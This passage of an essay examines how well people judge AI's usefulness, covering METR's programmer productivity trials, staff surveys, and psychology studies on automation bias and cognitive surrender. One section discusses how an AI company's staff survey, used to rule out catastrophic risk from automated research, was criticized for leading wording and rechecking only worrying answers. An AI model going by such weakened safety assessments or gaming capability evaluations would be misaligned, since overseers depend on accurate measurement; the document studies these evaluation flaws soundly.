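His follow-up makes this problem worse. In the original essay he asks for scientific studies, but in the follow-up he says that we must assume all of them are biased while the AI boom lasts and should wait until the bubble bursts. Together, the two essays provide a reason to dismiss any favorable evidence: a pleased user is experiencing subjective validation, the effect may be stronger if the user is unusually intelligent, and a study that finds a benefit was written by people who had a stake in the result, or whose institution did. Each of these explanations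 is sometimes true. But someone who applied them every time would reject AI just as firmly if it worked extremely well, so their rejection is not evidence about whether it works.

These explanations do not apply to all the evidence. The computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations do not depend on how anybody felt while using AI, and a biased institution cannot make an invalid proof pass the checker. The proofs do not show that AI saves a web developer any time, but they do count against Bjarnason's more general claims about the technology. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, written in May, a few months before the proofs, Bjarnason (2026) describes the output of large language models as "grossly mediocre" and says that the models' fundamental problems have hardly changed in four years.

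That essay's main argument is about harm. Bjarnason says his opinion of the technology hasn't changed, but his opinion of the software industry has become much worse. He compares his experience to reporting that lead paint poisons children, mentioning for completeness that it might make production a few percent cheaper, and then having most readers ask how to get the savings. He thinks the gains people report from AI are subjective and would be minor even if they were real, whereas the damage to education, security and vulnerable users is serious. This argument could succeed even if users are right about their own productivity, since nobody can discover what AI does to schools by using it to write code. The argument is weaker if the gains are large. Bjarnason mentions 5–10%, but Varda thought he had done weeks of work in days.

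In the same essay, Bjarnason makes an exception for speech-recognition models other than OpenAI's, which he thinks save a substantial amount of work in transcribing audio, even though the transcripts need heavy editing. He cites no trial for this, but the belief is reasonable because anyone can compare a transcript with the recording, and most people know roughly how long it takes to type one out. Ptacek would say much the same about code and its tests.

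### Critics' own experience

Critics of AI rely on experience as much as enthusiasts do. Ludicity mocks Ptacek for quoting an unnamed friend and points out that people can be sincerely wrong about their own productivity. In the same essay, Ludicity then describes conversations with more than 150 professionals over about a year. Some of them made Ludicity feel slow, but never because of their AI tools. Another acquaintance had watched an agent spend five hours failing to fix some tests. These stories are about as good as the one about the friend and have the same faults, since Ludicity chose whom to talk to and nobody timed anything.

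Research does not always stop people from relying on personal experience. METR, a research group, ran a randomized trial in which programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. In *AI makes them slower*, the developer cocoaphony praised the trial's design and concluded that we can't rely on people's own reports. But cocoaphony also found the result convincing because it "aligns well with my personal experience" of feeling faster than the clock would show. If the trial is right, that experience is poor evidence too, even though it agrees with the trial.

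An unfavorable experience may also be out of date. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes Karpathy's view that two groups are talking past each other. One tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The other uses the newest models inside coding agents. Both describe their experiences accurately, but they used different products. A single failed trial shows only that a particular model failed at a particular task, but people easily generalize from it, as they do from a single success.

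If enthusiasts blame every failure on an old model or an unskilled user, they too make their view impossible to correct. Ptacek comes close to this when he writes that AI tools only produce bad code "if you let them". Scattered Thoughts' *artificial adventures*, a programmer's account of trying agents on a number of small projects, is hard to dismiss in this way. Its criticism is more credible because it also reports what went well. It describes the agents as fast and extremely careful at filling in routine code, but terrible at making decisions.

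Some of the disagreement may not be about AI's abilities. Bjarnason thinks critics already considered software badly made before AI arrived, while fans thought it was fine and only wanted it made faster. The programmer Les Orchard, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly describes an old divide between people who love the craft of writing code and people who just want the program to exist. Two programmers could then watch the same agent produce the same mediocre but working code and truthfully report opposite results. Collinsworth, a critic, suggests less flatteringly that optimists expect to be among those who benefit from AI and not among those it harms. That may be true, but people who expect to lose their jobs to AI also have a motive to find it useless, so the interests of people on both sides are a reason to look harder at their evidence.

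### Gell-Mann amnesia

Experts who find mistakes in what AI says about their own field are prone to trusting what it says about other fields. The novelist Michael Crichton described the same inconsistency in newspaper readers, who find an article on a subject they know well full of mistakes, then turn the page and believe an article on a subject they know nothing about. He named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. Rupert applies the idea to AI, which sounds like a genius until you ask it about something you know. He adds that the effect persists even in people who have noticed it in themselves many times.

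A commenter in the forum discussion *Various LLM Smells* (2026) warns that if AI's work in some field looks much better than yours, you may not be good enough in that field to judge. Varda's experience fits this pattern. AI saved him little time on the software he knows best, but he found it incredibly useful in other people's complicated code. AI may be more helpful to newcomers, who have more to look up, or he may be worse at noticing its mistakes in code he doesn't know. He can't tell which from his own impressions, but the people who maintain that code could find out by checking his changes.

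In *Evolving Thoughts on AI*, Kiehl complains of colleagues who insist that a system works a certain way because Claude told them so and linked to the official standard. Kiehl knows that real systems often depart from the standard, but proving it takes time, and even a counterexample may not convince them. The colleagues' position is harder than Kiehl allows, because they can't check either Claude's articulate, sourced answer or the irritated expert's objection. They would do best to notice that the question is about how one system actually behaves, which Kiehl has seen and Claude may not have.

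Ptacek trusts AI in programming, where he is an expert, and is inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing, where he is not. This is the opposite of what Gell-Mann amnesia would predict. Ludicity thinks Ptacek has this backwards, because AI is better at writing than at programming and clumsy code does more lasting damage than a clumsy paragraph. Even so, praise for AI deserves more weight when it comes from people who know the field well enough to find the mistakes.

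Assuming that AI has the same error rate in every field as in one's own would also be a mistake. Newspapers may be about equally accurate on most subjects, but AI is much more uneven, and Karpathy's explanation of the two groups depends on this. Experts also tend to ask harder questions in their own field than outside it. Suppose a tax lawyer asks a chatbot 20 questions about tax law and finds three wrong answers. If she then asks it about Portuguese grammar, 15% is a sensible first guess at its error rate, which she should adjust as she learns more. She might lower it because her grammar questions are elementary and the chatbot was trained on a great deal of Portuguese. Gell-Mann amnesia means skipping this reasoning and treating the error rate as zero, but she would also be skipping it if she concluded from the three tax mistakes that the chatbot is useless for grammar.

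## How well people judge AI from their own use of it

Bray and Bjarnason disagreed about how often programmers wrongly believe that AI makes them faster. To find out, researchers have to time programmers with and without AI and ask them how much time they think it saved. METR, whose trial impressed cocoaphony, did both in the first half of 2025.

### What METR found when it timed programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take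 with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none.

The 246 tasks took about two hours each. The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the programmers' estimate is far outside the interval.

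The programmers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI but took 119 with it, a programmer who thinks AI saved 20% believes it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand (119 / 0.8). The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they did each task only once, so they couldn't notice that the 149 minutes should have been 100.

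Screen recordings suggest what may have misled the programmers. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made tasks feel shorter. Becker and colleagues could not tell how far programmers were accepting slower work because it was easier, though many kept using Cursor.

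The trial also bears on how much Bray could learn from ten friends. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. If their errors had been independent, averaging so many forecasts should have cancelled out most of the error, but both averages were further off than the programmers' own forecast. These people largely shared whatever misled them, as Bjarnason suspected Bray's colleagues did.

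The result is much weaker evidence of how useful AI is in general. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI little to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Varda similarly reported that AI helped him with the OAuth library but not much with software he knew intimately. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

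The method also has weaknesses, since the programmers knew when they could use AI and reported their own working hours, though the recordings provided a check. By simple averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. The 19% figure adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Other ways of measuring and calculating the effect also showed a slowdown.

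### When people guess too low

Programmers in an earlier experiment made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much AI had helped them. Sida Peng and three colleagues at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Participants guessed that the gain was about 35%.

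Participants may have underestimated the gain by even more than this suggests. Someone who finishes in 44% of the time works about 2.3 times as fast, so a participant who meant that Copilot let them produce 35% more per hour had noticed only about a quarter of the gain.

Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most programming and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, but neither objection explains why participants underestimated their own gain on the task they had just done.

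Across the two studies, the guesses and forecasts all fall between a 20% and a 39% improvement, while the measured effects range from 56% less time to 19% more. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but people may give a moderately favorable number whenever a tool seems to help. If so, "AI makes me about 30% faster" shows that the speaker likes the tool, but very little about the size of the effect, or even whether the tool saves time.

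### Why a second trial could not settle the matter

METR began another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time when programmers could use AI.

| Programmers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
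| Ten who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reports the new results as "a speedup of -18%" and a speedup of −4%, which are easy to misread as slowdowns but mean that tasks took less time with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the result for the returning programmers as essentially unchanged, although their tasks went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But the returning programmers' interval barely overlaps the original one, which suggests that something had changed.

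METR itself doesn't trust these numbers as a measure of AI's effect, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI.

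A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Across all ten, AI cuts the time from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a drop from 80 hours to 76, a saving of 5%.

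METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it doesn't know by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble telling how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

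The refusals don't prove that AI saves a lot of time. Many programmers in the first trial stuck with Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average. When METR invited one of them back, he hesitated because "I really like using AI!" People can reasonably dislike giving up a tool that makes work more pleasant, even if it doesn't make it faster. The refusals are better evidence when they come with a claim that a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, since an error that large would be hard to make, though not impossible.

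### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

These answers can all be honest. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, the same experiments take 38 hours, and she uses the other two to have an agent build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she is twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth a twentieth as much to her project as the experiments, the value of her week's work has risen by only 5%.

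People spend a good deal of their time with AI on work they would not have done without it. In another study, METR collected 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had an AI model estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. But in a sample of eight finished pieces of code by one staff member, three and a half were this kind of extra work, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR regards its figures as a loose upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become. Several staff members also estimated the time saved, and all gave lower figures than the model, so an AI model can evidently overestimate how long work would have taken without AI, too.

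Even the survey's figures for value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't. Two of the questions about value were roughly inverses of each other, so their answers should have matched, but they didn't.

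METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans toward thinking that this made their answers more accurate. It also says they may have overreacted to the trial, or their work may suit AI less well. Nobody timed the respondents, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. If METR's guess is right, knowing about the illusion helps people correct for it, a more hopeful result than Bjarnason expects.

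Companies often judge AI by counting code instead of asking people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This count doesn't rely on anyone's impressions, but it measures only quantity. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet took longer to finish than they did without it. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A programmer who sees only her own part of the process would notice the extra code but not the extra work it creates for her reviewers.

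A large enough increase in code may still be evidence of higher productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that eight times as much code makes a researcher at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. The lines METR counted in its trial are a reason to doubt that each line is as useful as before, although they came from much weaker models.

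### Staff impressions in safety assessments

A programmer who misjudges AI's effect on her own work may waste some money and time, but AI companies also use such judgments to decide whether a model is dangerous. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests of whether models could work independently had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

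METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, sets out several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%, so somebody who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as somebody who thought it was zero. The survey's opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it in deciding whether to rule out a higher level of risk, and the heading above the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

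Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them. But nobody went back to the other eleven, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Rechecking only the worrying answers corrects mistakes that made the model look more capable, but not those that made it look less capable. One of the five never answered the question directly, and the original report had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

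METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. The survey added little to this evidence.

METR worried that the survey would make AI look less capable than it was, whereas people in the trial thought AI was more helpful than it was. Readers therefore can't apply a standard discount to what people report about AI, because the error depends on what was asked and on what the person asking hoped to hear.

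Surveys of this kind can also be impossible for outsiders to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain from a later model while publishing almost nothing about the survey behind it. The essay argues that careful surveys of employees and managers are currently among the best ways to find out how much AI is speeding up the companies that build it, especially with models that outsiders can't use.

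In November METR published a more thorough investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

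The staff's own estimates were much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees voted in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, by adding emoji to a message. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The votes were also probably not independent, because colleagues can see one another's emoji on Slack.

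Twelve times and twice are answers to different questions, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power in training and because researchers find better methods. If better methods alone are to make overall progress twice as fast, researchers must find them perhaps two to three times as fast.
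2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × computing power). With the same computing power, going two to three times as fast then takes the square of that in labor, or 4 to 9 times as much.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. After several months, the necessary increase might be about 10 times.

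Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's 12 and stresses how uncertain the 10 is. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the second step. If labor counted for 70% and computing power for 30%, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 2.7 to 4.8. The calculation still shows that the polls and the benchmarks don't contradict each other, and that the 12 isn't a measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

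The benchmark figure is also less certain than "twice as fast" suggests. In METR's main analysis, scores on an index that combines many tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it to keep commercial secrets from competitors. Readers therefore have to defer to METR on the reasons for its confidence.

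These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from a figure in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

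The acceleration in AI R&D surprised many people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he was not surprised, but that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump; the evidence against that came from models the public had never used.

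### Learning from one success or failure

Most people's opinions of AI come from much smaller samples, sometimes a single answer. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people generalize from such experiences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants how an AI model or a person had answered one question, then asked how likely the same model or person was to answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

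People judged the models in regular ways, but the models' abilities often didn't match those judgments. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people would choose to give it. People soon stop relying on a weak model because it fails early and often. But when a strong model answers several difficult questions well, people trust it with others that seem similar, including some it gets wrong.

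Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested one source of these errors in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They proposed that people assume AI finds the same things hard as humans do. People would then take a mistake on a question most humans find easy as proof that the AI is generally incompetent, and a correct answer to one most humans find hard as proof that it is generally brilliant. The laboratory experiments supported this, and the resulting beliefs sometimes led participants to make poor decisions about whether to use the AI. The researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Equally unhelpful answers did more damage to parents' trust, and to their willingness to use the chatbot again, when the answers looked less like what a person might have said.

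The assumption works well for people. Suppose the woman with the house is hiring a decorator and thinks half of those in her area are competent. Competent decorators botch 1% of conversions from feet to meters, and incompetent ones botch 20%. If a candidate botches one, the chance that he is competent falls from 50% to about 5% (1 / 21). Suppose instead that a chatbot makes the same mistake, and that chatbots that estimate jobs well botch 10% of conversions while those that estimate badly botch 20%. The chance that this one estimates well falls only from 50% to 33% (10 / 30). If she reacts to the chatbot as she would to the decorator, she will reject a tool that may be quite useful.

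People are also more likely to discover that they trust AI too much than that they trust it too little. If a success makes the woman too confident, she will keep using the chatbot and may eventually see it fail, but if a failure makes her too pessimistic, she will stop asking and won't find out that she was wrong or that a newer model has fixed the problem. Karpathy changed his mind in December because he tried again. METR points out that records of people's AI use have a similar gap, because people mostly give AI the tasks they expect it to do well. A high success rate in these records doesn't show how well AI would do on tasks people didn't give it.

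### What each kind of evidence can show, and for how long

A randomized trial is the only one of these methods that directly measures what would have happened without AI. Trials are slow and expensive, and increasingly so as AI improves, because participants give up more by working without it and fewer agree to do so. METR's first trial, published in July 2025, tested tools from February to June of that year. By the following February, METR believed the result no longer described current tools. The trial's 19% figure applies to experts using Cursor and Claude 3.7 on their own code, though people still cite it as a fact about AI in general.

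The finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed may hold for longer, since it concerns people as well as tools. But METR knows of no other study that has compared people's own estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure. Subtracting 40 percentage points from a programmer's report this autumn would be a mistake. When an agent finishes in an afternoon what used to take a month, the programmer can badly misjudge the size of the speedup and still be right that there was one.

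Benchmarks are quick to repeat, so a new model can have scores on the day it is released. They measure what a model can do on tasks that are easy to grade, and METR warns that they often overstate what it does in practice. They go out of date once every good model gets nearly full marks, because the scores no longer distinguish between them. This is how Anthropic came to depend on 16 of its staff.

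A survey takes weeks and can cover thousands of people, including those inside companies whose models nobody else can use. Surveys are good for finding out what people do with AI and believe about it. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. Respondents to METR's survey put the increase in the value of their work from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so by their estimates, a survey's results are well out of date after a year.

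Personal use is the most current evidence and the only kind that covers exactly the user's own tasks. It can show that a model is able to do something, and it can reveal particular mistakes. It can also show how accurate the chatbot's answers are, if the user later learns the correct answers and keeps a record. The woman only has to write down the chatbot's estimate and her own before each job, then compare both with the hours the job took. She doesn't need a comparison group, because both estimates are for the same job.

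It is harder for her to tell whether the chatbot saves her time, but she could copy METR's method. Before each job she would toss a coin to decide whether to plan it with the chatbot, and then record her hours. Her result would be less precise than METR's, whose 246 tasks gave an interval from 2% to 39% longer. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so if her jobs vary as much as the programmers' tasks did, thirty of them would give an interval nearly three times as wide (√(246/30) ≈ 2.9). A chatbot that made no difference could then easily appear to cut her time by a third or increase it by half. Thirty jobs would be enough to reveal a very large effect, but at one job a week they would take about seven months, and the company might well have replaced the model by then.

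## Why people accept AI answers, including wrong ones

Almost everyone just reads a chatbot's answer and accepts it or doesn't, without keeping a careful record or tossing a coin before asking. Psychologists studied how people respond to advice long before chatbots existed, and some of their findings suggest that people should be hard to persuade.

### Advice, autopilots and forecasts

People give advice less weight than their own opinion, a pattern that Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call egocentric discounting. They also found that people quickly form a view of an adviser, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. *Seeking advice* describes discounting as the most consistent finding in this field. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests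 that participants discount advice because, although taking more of it would help them in the laboratory, they also live in a world where trusting too much can be very harmful.

People who work with automated systems often rely on them too much. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied this tendency, which they called automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite evidence against it.

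Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges never did. When the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the correct information was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%.

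Yet across all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that the unaided group did better. According to the NASA figures, that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

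In a follow-up with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a difference. But students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

Other researchers found people rejecting machines that outperformed them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict from old application files how well business students had done. Participants could tie their bonus to their own predictions or to those of a statistical model. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results. The model beat the human forecasters in all five experiments, but participants who had watched it were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than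 a person. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop using her GPS after it picks a slow route, though she would forgive herself for picking the same one.

This aversion may make forecasts worse. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, but those that did made fewer errors.

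In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation.

Both findings can be true because the participants were in different situations. People may trust an algorithm until they see it fail, and Logg's participants generally had not seen it fail. They were also comparing an algorithm with another person. In most of the aversion experiments, people chose between an algorithm and their own judgment, so egocentric discounting would have counted against the algorithm.

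Most chatbot users are more like Logg's participants, because they seldom find out which answers were wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to distrust a bad AI adviser only when told the correct answers.

### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to see what people do when asking a chatbot is optional. They introduced the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but still does the reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, which is outside the brain and can supply an answer before deliberation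 starts.

Participants solved seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It added a short explanation to both kinds of answer.

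Study 1 had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without AI and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to a chatbot scored 71.0% on puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not noticeably less confident.

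The 79.8% includes people who would have given a wrong answer without the AI, so it is not the share whom the AI misled. Out of 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. But they scored only about 14 points lower on those puzzles than people without AI. So in most of the 42 cases, the participant would probably have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot was offering the mistake that people tend to make on their own.

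Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People who used a correct chatbot under the time limit therefore did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. People with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more often than people without it.

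Study 3 had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%. If they had turned against the chatbot, as algorithm aversion would predict, they would have followed fewer of its right answers too. Perhaps they didn't because people can check a puzzle by thinking harder, which is of little use for predicting a student's career. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

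### When access to a fallible AI pays

Whether access helps depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be that share, and suppose that people go on behaving as they did in Study 1. Their accuracy with access is then

*p* × 71.0% + (1 − *p*) × 31.5%

This equals the unaided 45.8% when

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

So access pays if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and averaging the two scores gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. Participants gained, on average, from a chatbot that the researchers had set to fail on half the puzzles. The same calculation for Study 3 gives different thresholds:

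| | Score without AI | Score when AI is right | Score when AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The threshold is higher with payment and feedback mainly because people did much better on their own under those conditions, so the AI had less to add. The 53% is a rough estimate because each participant's score without AI in Study 3 came from only one puzzle. That score's confidence interval alone would allow a threshold from 34% to 71%.

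Current models solve puzzles like these nearly every time. Suppose, cautiously, that a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 right. People who behaved as in Study 1 would then lose far more by not using it than by surrendering to it. They would score about 67, whereas always following it would give them 90. They would miss 26 of the puzzles that the chatbot gets right, partly because they often don't ask it. If they learned to resist its ten wrong answers well enough to match people without AI on those puzzles, they would gain only one or two points.

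The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the harm from each error the AI causes is five times the benefit of each correct answer it adds, the threshold in Study 1 rises from 36% to about 74% (5 × 14.3 = 71.5, and 71.5 / (71.5 + 25.2) ≈ 0.74). People might also behave differently with a different AI. For example, they might stop checking one that was nearly always right, which would make its rare errors more harmful.

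### Whether surrender is irrational

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article about their research, says deference may be "entirely rational" in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

Whether it was rational for these participants to follow the chatbot depends on what they had reason to believe, and they did not know that the researchers had tampered with it. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right nine times in ten, and herself less than half the time, has good reason to follow it and to feel more confident afterwards. Participants in Study 1 grew more confident even though half the answers were wrong, but they received no feedback that could have shown them this.

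Participants can still be criticized for not checking the answer. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which anyone can work out in a few seconds. Participants who received payment and feedback evidently checked more, so many of the others could have checked but didn't. That may have been reasonable, since nothing depended on the answers, but it would be a poor habit when the answers matter, as on a tax return.

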